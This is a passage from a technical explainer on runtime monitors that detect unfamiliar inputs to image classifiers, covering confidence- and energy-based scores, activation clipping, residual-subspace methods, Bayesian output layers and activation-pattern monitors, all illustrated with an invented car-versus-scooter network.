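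| Score | A, a car | B, a scooter |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.982 | 0.993 |
| Softmax confidence at T = 3 | 0.791 | 0.839 |
| Largest logit | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Energy score | 3.52 | 3.71 |

The scores are related by a short identity:

log(softmax confidence) = largest logit − energy score

The logarithm of softmax confidence is the largest logit minus the energy score. Both tend to be higher for familiar inputs, so the subtraction removes much of the difference that a monitor could use. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a network trained on CIFAR10 had a confidence of 1.0 on a CIFAR10 image and 0.99 on a photograph of a house number, but the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. Over six sets of unfamiliar images, replacing softmax confidence with the energy score cut the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two of the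 six sets, textures and house numbers.

Liu and colleagues argue that training raises the energy score of familiar inputs because it raises the logit of the correct class, which contributes most to the score. This is at most a tendency, because the training loss depends only on the softmax outputs. Adding the same amount to every logit changes the energy score but not the loss, so the loss does not determine the score's overall level.

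The energy score does not consistently outperform softmax confidence on ImageNet classifiers. *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) reports an average FPR95, where lower is better, of 57.5% for the energy score and 64.8% for softmax confidence on a ResNet-50. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) compares the two on six other networks, and the energy score had the lower average AUROC on three of them. The difference was largest on a ResNet-50 variant, where the energy score averaged 0.71 and softmax confidence 0.78.

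### Why strange inputs can get high confidence

Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 photographs of clothing. It classified about 4,000 of them as digits with a confidence of 0.95 or more. Softmax outputs must sum to one over the ten digits, so the classifier cannot assign any probability to "none of these". If a shoe produces an activation for 7 that is even moderately higher than those for the other digits, it is classified as a 7 with high confidence. With a temperature of 3 and a cutoff of 0.6, Cheng and colleagues could reject many of the clothing images while maintaining performance on digits.

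A monitor can use confidence even when a network is highly confident on many strange images, as long as its confidence is usually higher on familiar ones. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) tested another digit classifier, whose average confidence was 0.991 on digits and 0.654 on clothing. Ranking the images by confidence separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.972. On handwritten letters, which look more like digits, average confidence was 0.821 and the AUROC fell to 0.883.

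Hein and colleagues also proved that confidence must fail for some inputs, however well the network works on ordinary ones. Their theorem follows from the shape of the function that a ReLU network computes. The network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries. Within a region, the same neurons are on for every input, so the logits are a linear function of the input x plus a constant:

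z = Vx + a

Now multiply x by a growing number α. The point αx moves outward along a straight line, and because the regions are convex and finite in number, the line finally enters one that it never leaves. If v_k is the row of V for class k, the lead of class k over class j in that region is

z_k − z_j = α(v_k − v_j) · x + (a_k − a_j)

The class with the largest v_k · x gains on every other class in proportion to α, so its softmax confidence approaches 1.

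The theorem covers networks built from fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or leaky ReLU, including those with average or max pooling. No two rows of V may be identical within a region, because two classes with the same row would keep a constant gap between their scores. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network breaking this condition. The result holds for almost every direction x, except those in which two classes tie exactly. The inputs must also be able to grow without limit. This condition matters most in practice because pixel values have a maximum.

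Hein and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until the confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for the digit classifier, 8.1 for a CIFAR10 classifier and 28.1 for a classifier of house numbers. They then forced the pixel values back into the valid range. At least 98.7% of the resulting images still had a confidence above 95%, so high confidence on noise also occurs within the range of pixel values that a camera can produce.

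Temperature scaling cannot remove this overconfidence. Dividing the logits by T divides the top logit's lead by T, but the lead still grows with α. The overconfidence comes from this unlimited linear growth. Hein and colleagues contrast it with radial basis function networks, an older design in which each logit depends on the distances from the input to stored training points. Far from all of these points, these networks give every class nearly equal confidence.

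They also tried to solve the problem by training networks to give low confidence on noise. For a CIFAR10 classifier, this reduced the average confidence on noise from 0.825 to 0.100, the minimum for ten classes. On photographs from CIFAR100, which show other kinds of objects, the average stayed at 0.764. A picture of a scooter resembles these photographs more than noise. It isn't far from the training data in the sense of the theorem, but its high value on neuron 1 raises the confidence of its classification by the same arithmetic on a small scale.

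### The length of the activation vector

A logit without its bias depends on the direction and the length of the activation vector h:

w_k · h = ‖w_k‖ ‖h‖ cos θ_k

Here θ_k is the angle between h and the weight vector of class k, and the length ‖h‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared activations. Ignoring the biases, doubling the length of h without changing its direction doubles every gap between logits, which raises the confidence.

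A vector's length helps identify unfamiliar inputs because familiar ones usually produce longer vectors. *T2FNorm* (2023) explains that a ReLU neuron in this layer tends to be active when the image contains a feature learned from the training data. An unfamiliar image contains fewer such features, so more neurons stay near zero. The simplest length-based monitor rejects an input whose vector is too short.

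The scooter would pass because its vector has a length of √(2.6² + 0.2²) = 2.61, while the mean of the three recorded cars, (2, 0, 1, 0), has a length of only 2.24. The scooter lacks one of the two usual features, but its high value on neuron 1 still makes its vector longer than the mean. Length alone cannot distinguish many moderate activations from a few very large ones.

Real networks do not always follow the rule either. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports cases that break the assumption behind length-based monitors and suggests that they may need specially trained networks. It also finds that length distorts distance-based scores. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) finds that length separates familiar from unfamiliar images better in the next-to-last block of layers than in the last one.

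### Clipping unusually large activations

If a few very large activations cause the excess confidence, a monitor can limit them. ReAct, a method from Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, replaces each activation in the last hidden layer by

h̄ᵢ = min(hᵢ, c)

and computes the logits from the clipped values. The usual threshold c is the 90th percentile of the activations on familiar data, so nine in ten familiar activations stay as they are. The monitor then applies an ordinary score, such as the energy score, to the new logits. The network can keep using the original activations for its decision, so clipping need not cost any accuracy.

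In the invented network, the 90th percentile of the twelve recorded activations is about 2. Clipping at 2 leaves the car, (2, 0, 1, 0), unchanged, with an energy score of 3.52. The scooter becomes (2, 0, 0, 0.2), its logits fall to 2.8 and −0.96, and its energy score drops from 3.71 to 2.82. That is below the lowest score of any recorded car, 3.04. Before clipping, the scooter's high activation on neuron 1 had offset its zero activation on neuron 3 in the energy score.

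Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. On familiar images, the average activation was nearly the same for all neurons. On strange images, it varied much more between neurons, and some had very high averages. Clipping high activations reduced the average FPR95 of the energy score on four sets of strange images from 58.4% to 31.4%. The result depended on the threshold. Clipping at the 80th percentile gave 41.5%, and clipping at the 65th gave 74.6%, which is worse than not clipping.

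Sun and colleagues trace the large activations partly to batch normalization, a common step that subtracts a neuron's training average from its value and divides the result by the training standard deviation. If the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, a strange scene that raises the value to 3 produces (3 − 1)/0.5 = 4. When Sun and colleagues computed the average and standard deviation from a batch of strange images instead, the activations looked ordinary, and the AUROC on one set rose from 0.900 to 0.996. A deployed monitor cannot do this, because it would have to know in advance which images are strange. Batch normalization also cannot be the whole explanation, since networks trained with two other kinds of normalization had similarly irregular activations.

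Clipping helps only when strange inputs produce unusually large activations. It reduced FPR95 by 35 percentage points on iNaturalist, which contains photographs of plant and animal species, but by only 6 points on images of textures. In tests by Wang and colleagues, it barely changed the average AUROC on the image classifier ViT, from 0.949 to 0.951. On another network, RepVGG, the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. Engineers therefore have to test clipping on their own network before relying on it.

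### Directions that the output ignores

Clipping changes what reaches the logits, but some differences between activation vectors never reach them at all. Consider a third input, C, with activations (2.5, 0.5, 0, 0). Its logits are

car: 1.5 × 2.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 3.5

truck: −0.5 × 2.5 + 1.5 × 0.5 = −0.5

These are also the logits of the ordinary car, A, so every score in the table above is the same for both inputs. But neuron 2 was off and neuron 3 was on for every recorded car, while in C, neuron 2 is on and neuron 3 is off. The difference C − A is (0.5, 0.5, −1, 0), which changes the car logit by 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.5 = 0 and the truck logit by −0.25 + 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.

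Such directions form the null space of the output weights. The invented network has four neurons and two logits, so its null space has two dimensions. Training on labels doesn't directly constrain the activations in the null space. NuSA, an earlier method that Wang and colleagues discuss, measures how much of the activation vector lies outside the null space. In their tests on the image classifier BiT, NuSA detected textures with an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.869 for the best score based on the outputs.

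ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, finds unusual directions from the training data instead of the weights. First it finds the principal space, the directions that account for most of the training activations. (These are the leading eigenvectors of XᵀX, where each row of X holds the activations for one training image, after a shift that removes the biases.) The part of a new vector that lies outside this space is its residual, r. ViM turns the length of the residual into a logit for an imaginary extra class, "strange":

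z₀ = α‖r‖

The constant α is the average largest logit on the training images divided by their average residual length, which puts z₀ on the same scale as the real logits. The score is the softmax output for the imaginary class. It ranks inputs in the same order as

α‖r‖ − log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

so ViM is the scaled residual minus the energy score. An input looks strange if it has a large component in unusual directions, or if its logits give little support to any class.

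In the invented network, one direction, roughly (0.90, 0, 0.44, 0), accounts for nearly all of the recorded activations, and α is about 14.2. By the formula above, the three recorded cars score between −3.1 and 2.4, the scooter scores 12.7 and C scores 13.5. Both strange inputs score far above the recorded cars, even though one of them has the logits of an ordinary car.

The residual and the logits detect different things. These are the AUROC values that Wang and colleagues measured on BiT, trained on ImageNet:

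| Score | iNaturalist (species) | OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | Texture | ImageNet-O (chosen to fool detectors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.879 | 0.842 | 0.798 | 0.571 |
| Energy score | 0.845 | 0.848 | 0.811 | 0.636 |
| Residual alone | 0.768 | 0.806 | 0.977 | 0.816 |
| ViM | 0.893 | 0.915 | 0.989 | 0.839 |

The residual detects textures almost perfectly but does worst on iNaturalist. Wang and colleagues explain that the residual contains no information about which class an input resembles, and that telling species apart depends on such subtle differences. The iNaturalist images also had the smallest residuals of the four sets. On each of six networks, the combined score had the highest average AUROC of the nine methods they tried, but this advantage does not carry over to every network. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and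 Roth, 2025) reports that ViM averaged 0.859 on a standard ResNet-50, slightly below the plain energy score's 0.862.

Zöngür and colleagues go back to the output weights, but they also use directions that affect the logits only a little. Their method, ActSub, applies a singular value decomposition to the weight matrix:

W = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular directions in the last hidden layer. Each has a singular value in Σ, the distance the logits move when h moves one unit in that direction. ActSub calls the directions with large singular values decisive and the rest insignificant. The insignificant directions include the null space, where the singular values are zero, and usually the direction that raises all logits equally, which doesn't change the softmax output. The method places the boundary so that the decisive and insignificant components of a training vector have about the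 same length on average.

ActSub computes a separate score from each component. For the insignificant component, it measures the angle between the new vector and the most similar vectors from a random tenth of the training images. For the decisive component, it limits or rescales the activations, as ReAct does, and computes the energy score. Removing the insignificant component first makes this step more consistent. In the invented network, A and C have the same logits, but clipping at 2 without this removal gives them energy scores of 3.52 and 2.80. The difference is useful here by chance. It comes from a direction that has no effect on the decision, and in general it could equally push a familiar input below the threshold.

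Zöngür and colleagues tested the components on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In the table, a small shift means novel classes that resemble ImageNet classes, and a large shift means images that differ more, such as textures. In this test, ActSub applied the rescaling method SCALE to the decisive component.

| Score | AUROC, small shift | FPR95, small shift | AUROC, large shift | FPR95, large shift |
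|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.759 | 68.6% | 0.895 | 38.4% |
| SCALE on the whole vector | 0.814 | 59.8% | 0.965 | 16.5% |
| Insignificant component only | 0.675 | 76.3% | 0.927 | 29.5% |
| Decisive component only | 0.849 | 56.4% | 0.936 | 29.3% |
| ActSub (both) | 0.842 | 52.6% | 0.970 | 14.3% |

For large shifts, the directions that barely affect the output provide good evidence. Measuring the angles in this insignificant component gave an AUROC of 0.927, compared with only 0.763 in the decisive component. Zöngür and colleagues suggest that training pulls all inputs, even unfamiliar ones, toward the directions that separate the known classes, while the other directions preserve more of what is distinctive about each input. For small shifts, the insignificant component is weak and the improvement comes from the decisive one, but even the combined method has an FPR95 above 50%.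 The combined method also needs access to training data and a weighting between the two scores that varies from network to network.

### Uncertainty about the output weights

All of these methods treat the output weights as exact, but other weights might fit the training data nearly as well and give different predictions for an unusual input. A Bayesian treatment represents the weights by a probability distribution and averages the prediction over it. Doing this for the whole network takes a lot of computation, but Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) showed in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that treating only the output weights this way can prevent confidence from approaching 1 far from the data.

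Their proof covers two classes, for which a single vector of weights gives the lead of one class over the other. Suppose that these weights follow a normal distribution with mean μ (the trained weights) and covariance Σ, which here describes their uncertainty. The averaged prediction is then approximately σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the two-class form of softmax and

z = μ · h / √(1 + (π/8) hᵀΣh)

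The numerator is the ordinary gap between the logits. The term hᵀΣh in the denominator is the uncertainty of that gap, and it grows when h is long or when its active neurons have uncertain weights. The denominator is always positive, so it doesn't change the sign of z or the decision.

When h grows by a factor α, the numerator and the square root both grow roughly in proportion to α, so z levels off. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the confidence far from the data cannot exceed

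σ( ‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ_min) )

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the variance in the direction where the weights are most certain. To obtain Σ they use a Laplace approximation, which derives it from the curvature of the loss around the trained weights. If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, the data have determined that weight well. This works on a network that has already been trained and costs little. Predictions for the CIFAR10 test set took 1.7 seconds instead of 1.2, while one method that treats all layers took 100.

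The limit on confidence can still be very close to 1. In the invented network, μ is the car weights minus the truck weights, (2, −2, 0, −1.2). Suppose the weights from neurons 1 to 3 each have a variance of 0.1 and the weight from neuron 4, which was rarely active in training, has a variance of 2. The confidence falls from 0.982 to 0.975 for the car and from 0.993 to 0.987 for the scooter. The scooter activates the uncertain neuron at only 0.2, which adds 2 × 0.2² = 0.08 to the uncertainty. Even if the scooter's activations grew indefinitely, the confidence would level off at 0.9999.

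The experiments by Kristiadi and colleagues, most of which go beyond the two-class proof, gave similarly uneven results. On noise images with pixel values multiplied by 2,000, the Bayesian output layer reduced a CIFAR10 classifier's average confidence from 98.7% to 17.4%, but a digit classifier's confidence stayed at 99.9%. On realistic unfamiliar images, the layer reduced confidence more than it improved detection. When the CIFAR10 classifier received photographs of house numbers, its average confidence fell from 62.5% to 45.9%, but the AUROC for detecting them rose only from 0.958 to 0.964, partly because confidence on ordinary images fell as well.

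The method accounts for uncertainty in the output weights but treats the features they act on as given. If the earlier layers turn an unfamiliar object into familiar activations, the uncertainty from the output weights is as low as for a familiar object.

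## Monitors that record which neurons are on

The simplest way to record the last hidden layer is to store only whether each neuron is on or off. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka built their 2018 monitor from such records, and later work has changed individual steps of their method.

An activation pattern is a row of ones and zeros, with 1 for each neuron above zero and 0 for each neuron that is off. In the invented car-and-truck network, the activations (2, 0, 1, 0) become the pattern 1010. A layer of n neurons allows 2ⁿ patterns, but in practice the patterns are far from arbitrary, which is why a record of the training patterns can be useful. *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns* (Olber, Radlak and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier theoretical work showing that ReLU networks use far fewer patterns than their size would allow.

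### How the 2018 monitor works

After training, the engineers run the training images through the network again and discard every image that it misclassifies. For each remaining image, they record which monitored neurons are on and add that pattern to a set for the image's class. If they kept the misclassified images, a pattern from a truck that the network classified as a car would lead the monitor to accept the same mistake later.

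Requiring an exact match with a recorded pattern is strict, since one neuron in a different state is enough for a warning. The monitor therefore enlarges each set using the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two patterns differ. If S_c is the set of recorded patterns for class c, the enlarged set is

S_c(γ) = all patterns within Hamming distance γ of some pattern in S_c

where γ (gamma) is a whole number that the engineers choose. When the network later assigns a new input to class c, the monitor looks for the input's pattern in S_c(γ) and gives a warning if it is not there. It does not consult the sets of the other classes.

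All three recorded cars in the invented network have the pattern 1010, so the set for "car" starts with one entry. The table shows the ordinary car A, the scooter B and input C, which has the same logits as A.

| Input | Pattern | Distance from 1010 | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a car | 1010 | 0 | accept | accept | accept |
| B, a scooter | 1001 | 2 | reject | reject | accept |
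| C | 1100 | 2 | reject | reject | accept |

With γ at 0 or 1, the monitor rejects both strange inputs, although the network is more confident about the scooter than about the car. With γ at 2, it accepts both, and the set then contains 11 of the 16 possible patterns. The same γ is much stricter in a wider layer. With 21 neurons, 232 of the roughly 2.1 million possible patterns are within distance 2 of any one recorded pattern.

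The pattern leaves out how strongly a neuron is on. An input with activations (20, 0, 0.01, 0) also has the pattern 1010, so the monitor would accept it even at γ = 0, although neuron 1's activation was nowhere near 20 for any recorded car.

### Storing the patterns in a decision diagram

The enlarged sets can be huge. In a layer of 200 neurons, a single pattern has 20,100 others within distance 2, and a real record starts with many patterns. The 2018 monitor stores each set as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a data structure used in hardware and software verification.

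A BDD resembles a flow chart. Each box tests whether a particular neuron is on, and the result leads to another box or to a verdict, "in the set" or "not in the set". The tests always come in the same order. The diagram stays small because routes that continue the same way share their remaining boxes, and because it omits any test whose result makes no difference.

For example, the diagram for the "car" set at γ = 1 compares each neuron with its digit in 1010 and tracks only whether there has been a mismatch so far. After a second mismatch, the answer is "not in the set". If the first three neurons all match, the fourth can be on or off, so the diagram doesn't check it. Six boxes are enough for the five patterns in the set. For a set built from one 200-neuron pattern at γ = 2, fewer than 600 boxes represent all 20,101 patterns.

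Enlarging a set is also simple. Dropping the condition on one neuron adds the patterns that differ from a recorded one only at that neuron. Doing this separately for each neuron and taking the union of the results enlarges the set by one step of Hamming distance, and repeating the whole procedure γ times gives the final set.

A lookup checks each neuron at most once, however many patterns the set contains. But the diagram can be large, because thousands of irregular patterns share fewer routes than those in the example above. Its size also depends on the order in which it checks the neurons. Cheng and colleagues note in their 2023 tutorial that finding the best order is NP-complete, which means there is no known efficient general solution, so engineers use rules of thumb to reorder the neurons before they deploy the monitor.

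This is why the monitor is limited to about 200 neurons, and why they are selected by output weight, as described earlier. Leaving neurons out makes the monitor more permissive, because it accepts any value for them. If a monitor covers 21 of 84 neurons, each pattern it stores matches 2⁶³ patterns of the full layer, or about nine billion billion. This makes the monitor far more permissive than any small γ would.

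### The two experiments of 2018

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka tested the monitor on the last hidden layer of two convolutional image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for German traffic signs.

On the digits, the monitor caught about 69% of the network's errors at γ = 0, 37% at γ = 1 and 16% at γ = 2. Each figure is calculated from published rates, as the share of images that led to a warning times the share of those warnings that were errors, divided by the network's error rate. Raising γ can only remove warnings, so false alarms fall along with detections. Engineers raise it because the remaining warnings are more likely to concern real errors. But at γ = 2 the monitor missed too many errors to serve as the only protection against misclassified digits, even though the digits are among the easiest images in the field.

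The traffic-sign classifier distinguishes 43 kinds of sign, but the experiment included a monitor only for the stop sign, using 21 of the layer's 84 neurons. At γ = 0, most of its warnings were false alarms. The calculation for the digits does not apply here because the network's error rate covers all 43 kinds of sign while the monitor covers one, and the published rates may not all refer to the same set of images. The results also don't show how well monitors for the other 42 signs would have worked.

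### What a warning proves

The 2018 paper claims a "sure guarantee" for its warnings, which holds but is narrow. If the monitor rejects a decision for class c, then no correctly classified training image of class c had a pattern within distance γ on the monitored neurons, because the monitor's set contains the patterns of all those images. A monitor with a statistical threshold has no such guarantee, because it may reject some of the images used to build it. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, considers the guarantee useful for certifying a vehicle, because engineers can state exactly what a warning means.

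A warning does not mean that the decision is wrong. Even the stop-sign monitor's false alarms at γ = 0 satisfied the guarantee. The absence of a warning proves even less, because the enlargement may have added the pattern to the set although no training image produced it, or the input may differ from the training images in neurons that the monitor ignores.

Hamming distance is also an imperfect measure of similarity. A straight line between two inputs of a ReLU network crosses a series of regions, each with its own pattern. *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) and *The Space Between* (2025) compare such lines with the corresponding routes from pattern to pattern. The second paper illustrates a case in which two regions are closer to each other in Hamming distance than either is to a region between them. Adding every pattern within distance γ of a recorded one could then admit the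 far region and leave out the one in between. Both papers count all of a network's hidden neurons, so the effect may be weaker or stronger in a single layer.

A safety case for a car needs a statistical estimate of how often accepted decisions are wrong. *Supporting a SOTIF Safety Argument by Activation Pattern Monitoring with Statistical Guarantees* (Ehlers, Kamdoum Deameni and Maslov, 2025) moves in this direction by connecting pattern monitoring to SOTIF, the part of automotive safety that covers hazards arising when nothing has broken but the system misjudges its surroundings.

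### Allowing for small changes in the input

When Cheng moved from standard datasets to a laboratory race track, the monitors gave too many false alarms. The network on the track turned camera images into waypoints for a vehicle to follow. Slight changes in daylight changed some patterns, and enlarging the sets with validation data did not solve the problem. Cheng considers a false alarm rate of around 1% unacceptable for automated driving. At ten images a second, that would mean a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

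The Hamming enlargement treats all neurons alike, but a small change in the image may be able to switch some neurons and not others. Cheng's 2020 construction works out which ones. It assumes that each value at a chosen layer (the pixels, or the features of a later layer) can change by up to Δ, then calculates the lowest and highest values each monitored neuron could reach.

Suppose that neuron 4 in the invented network receives two features, a and b, and computes ReLU(2a − b − 0.9). For a training car with a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the sum is −0.1 and the neuron is off. If both features can change by 0.1, the sum lies between

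2 × 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.4 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 − 0.9 = 0.2

so the neuron could be either off or on. The monitor records a "don't care" for it, and if the other three neurons cannot switch, the car's pattern becomes 101–, which stands for 1010 and 1011. The scooter, 1001, is still outside the set because neuron 3 is off. Enlarging the set with γ = 1 would also have added 0010, 1110 and 1000, which no small change to this car could produce. A BDD handles a "don't care" easily, by skipping the question.

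The monitor is therefore also guaranteed to accept, without a warning, any input that differs from some training image by at most Δ in every number at the chosen layer. The calculation takes the worst case for each neuron separately, so the ranges can be wider than real images would produce, and the set may then include more patterns than necessary. The guarantee does not cover larger differences, such as a change in daylight that alters the pixels by more than Δ.

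On the race track, the best of the original monitors raised false alarms on 0.62% of images, and the new construction reduced this to 0.125%. At ten images a second, false alarms would come about every 80 seconds on average instead of every 16. Cheng reports that the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before, but gives no detection rates, so it is hard to judge whether the new construction weakened detection. Some of the monitors raised no false alarms but were of little use, because they hardly ever gave a warning.

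### More than two states per neuron

The same paper also proposes dividing a neuron's values into more than two ranges. With three thresholds, c₁ < c₂ < c₃, two bits per neuron can record four ranges:

| Activation v | Code |
|---|---|
| v ≤ c₁ | 00 |
| c₁ < v < c₂ | 01 |
| c₂ ≤ v ≤ c₃ | 10 |
| v > c₃ | 11 |

Suppose the thresholds for neuron 1 in the invented network are 0, 1.5 and 2.5. The recorded cars, with values from 1.6 to 2.4, have the code 10. The scooter, at 2.6, has the code 11. An on/off monitor cannot distinguish the scooter from the cars by this neuron, which is on in every case. The finer code would also catch the input with an activation of 20.

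One drawback is size, since each neuron now takes up two questions in the diagram instead of one. Another, which Cheng and colleagues point out in the tutorial, is that the Hamming distance no longer reflects how far apart two ranges are. The neighbouring ranges 01 and 10 differ in two bits, while 00 and 10, which have 01 between them, differ in only one. An enlargement by γ = 1 would therefore allow a jump from 00 to 10 but not the smaller jump from 01 to 10. Cheng's construction for small changes still works, because it lists the codes that a neuron could reach. For example, a neuron that might end up on either side of c₂ gets both 01 and 10. The paper gives no separate results for this version.

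### Replacing the diagram with a search

Olber and colleagues, from Warsaw University of Technology, the Silesian University of Technology and the chip company NVIDIA, consider the 2018 monitor too inefficient for any modern network. Their version does without the diagram. It keeps all the training patterns in a large array, and for each new input it finds the smallest Hamming distance to any of them:

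d_min = the minimum of d(p, q) over all training patterns q

Computing the distance takes two very fast operations. The exclusive-or (XOR) of two patterns has a 1 wherever they differ, so 1010 XOR 1001 = 0011, and counting the ones gives a distance of 2. A graphics processor can do this for tens of thousands of patterns in parallel. Storing 50,000 patterns of 512 bits takes only 3.2 megabytes.

For the same patterns, rejecting an input when d_min exceeds γ gives the same answer as looking it up in a set enlarged by γ. With the search, engineers can change the threshold without rebuilding anything, but the amount of computation grows with the number of training images, unlike in a BDD lookup. Olber and colleagues also made a more consequential change by comparing the input with the training patterns of all classes, not only those of the predicted class. If a truck had the pattern of an ordinary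 car and the network classified it as a truck, their monitor would not reject it.

*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025) still uses BDDs, but its monitor compares new inputs directly with earlier ones, without looking at neurons. The monitor first uses a BDD to check whether any earlier input fell into the same small cell of the input space or an adjacent one. Usually none did, so the monitor can skip the slow exact search.

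The search also made it practical to monitor convolutional layers, which produce a grid of numbers for each channel. Olber and colleagues reduce each channel to its largest value, then set the channel to 1, or "on", only if this value is above a chosen percentile for the layer, rather than just above zero. At the 90th percentile, about 51 of 512 channels are on. Several layers can be combined by majority vote, or by adding up their distances after scaling them and subtracting each layer's threshold.

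Olber and colleagues justify using only ones and zeros by proving that when a ReLU neuron is off for a training image, that image does not change the neuron's incoming weights. A pattern therefore lists the neurons that an image helped to train. This is a good reason to record the pattern, but it does not show that the size of the activations adds no information.

They tested the method in 308 combinations of seven image datasets. Each combination used one dataset as the familiar one, a second to tune the monitor and a third to test it, so tuning never used the unfamiliar test images. The table compares the method's best version for each network with other methods. Mahalanobis distance measures how far activations lie from a class mean, allowing for their usual spread.

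| Method | AUROC, VGG-16 | AUROC, ResNet-50 | Time per image, VGG-16 | Time per image, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On/off patterns | 0.914 | 0.857 | 8 ms | 15 ms |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.884 | 0.846 | 217 ms | 86 ms |
| ODIN | 0.865 | 0.856 | 10 ms | 28 ms |
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.825 | 3 ms | 8 ms |
| ReAct | 0.812 | 0.846 | 3 ms | 8 ms |
| Softmax confidence | 0.762 | 0.762 | 2 ms | 7 ms |

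The patterns had a clear lead on VGG-16 and almost none on ResNet-50. Results also differed widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. For a VGG-16 trained on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the AUROC was 0.929 for the patterns and 0.749 for ODIN. ODIN did better on a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR10, with 0.915 against 0.836 for the patterns.

The choice of layer and percentile also matters a great deal. Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary material for Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, found no single layer or percentile that was best for all datasets. In one test they monitored the fifth layer of a VGG-16 trained on pictures of clothing. At the 30th percentile, the monitor separated clothing from handwritten digits with 83% accuracy and from random noise with 67%. At the 90th percentile, accuracy fell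 to 64% for digits and rose to 79% for noise. Tuning this monitor on noise would have made it worse at detecting digits, and nobody knows in advance which kind of unfamiliar image a monitor will receive in use.

### Patterns with a proof attached

A class can also have a single pattern that allows either state for many neurons. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) build such a pattern from the training inputs of a class, with one entry for each hidden neuron in the network. The entry is 1 if at least a share δ of the inputs (99%, for example) turn the neuron on, and 0 if at least that share leave it off. Otherwise the entry is an asterisk, which means that the neuron can be on or off.

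They then use a verifier, a program that searches for mathematical proofs about networks, to show that the network assigns every input with this pattern to the class. If they can't prove this for all such inputs, they can limit the proof to those within a set distance of a reference input. A pattern with such a proof can serve as a formal specification of the class.

The initial patterns fix more neurons than the proof needs. To find a minimal pattern, the simplest of their algorithms replaces one entry at a time with an asterisk and reruns the verifier after each change. It keeps the asterisk if the proof still succeeds and restores the old entry if not. No further entry can be dropped from the final pattern, though trying the entries in a different order might have led to a different minimal pattern.

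The last hidden layer of the invented network is small enough to do this by hand. The car logit's lead over the truck logit is

2h₁ − 2h₂ − 1.2h₄

For the pattern 1010, neurons 2 and 4 are off, so the lead is 2h₁. Neuron 1 is on, so the lead is always positive and the decision is always "car". Neuron 3 does not appear in the formula, so its entry can become an asterisk. The other entries have to stay, because the lead might be negative if neuron 2 or 4 could be on, and it might be zero if neuron 1 could be off. The minimal pattern is therefore 10∗0.

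Geng and colleagues applied the method to a breast cancer diagnosis network with four layers of 32 neurons and to a digit classifier with four layers of 256.

| Class | Neurons fixed at first | Neurons fixed in the minimal pattern | Test inputs covered at first | Test inputs covered by the minimal pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer data, label 0 | 102 | 31 | 81.40% | 95.35% |
| Breast cancer data, label 1 | 93 | 32 | 80.28% | 94.37% |
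| Digit 0 | 751 | 480 | 71.51% | 98.78% |
| Digit 1 | 745 | 491 | 70.11% | 98.59% |
| Digit 4 | 712 | 506 | 75.24% | 97.45% |

For comparison, specifications in this field usually cover all images that differ from a reference image by at most a small amount per pixel. At the largest amount used in the annual verifier competition, such specifications covered none of the digit test images.

The proofs take time. Finding the minimal pattern for the digit 0 required 751 runs of the verifier, each with a limit of five minutes. A faster algorithm that drops random groups of entries needed only 33 runs, but its pattern kept 532 neurons and covered 93.01% of the test images. Verification was infeasible for VGG-19, which has 8,192 neurons in the layers under study, so Geng and colleagues could only estimate which neurons mattered. The estimated patterns covered about 40% of the training images of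 their classes on average, but they rejected all the adversarial examples (images altered slightly to make the network misclassify them) in the test.

A monitor that uses minimal patterns can accept a wrong decision, because the proof guarantees only what the network will decide, not that the decision is correct. In the invented example, the minimal pattern drops neuron 3 because it has no influence on the decision, but neuron 3 was one of the two neurons that revealed the scooter. A different scooter with the pattern 1000 would match 10∗0, and the proof would guarantee that the network will classify it as a car. The original monitor, at γ = 0, would have rejected this scooter.

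A monitor can also use on/off patterns to organize a more detailed record. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) groups training inputs by the Hamming distance between their patterns, so inputs in the same group have nearly the same neurons on. It then records the range of activation values within each group, which adds the information about size that the patterns leave out.

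## Monitors that record value ranges or distances

An on/off pattern does not distinguish an activation of 0.01 from one of 20. The box monitor, which Henzinger and colleagues proposed a year after the first pattern monitor, instead records each neuron's lowest and highest values. It works with any activation function, whereas on/off patterns need neurons that switch off.

### How the box monitor works

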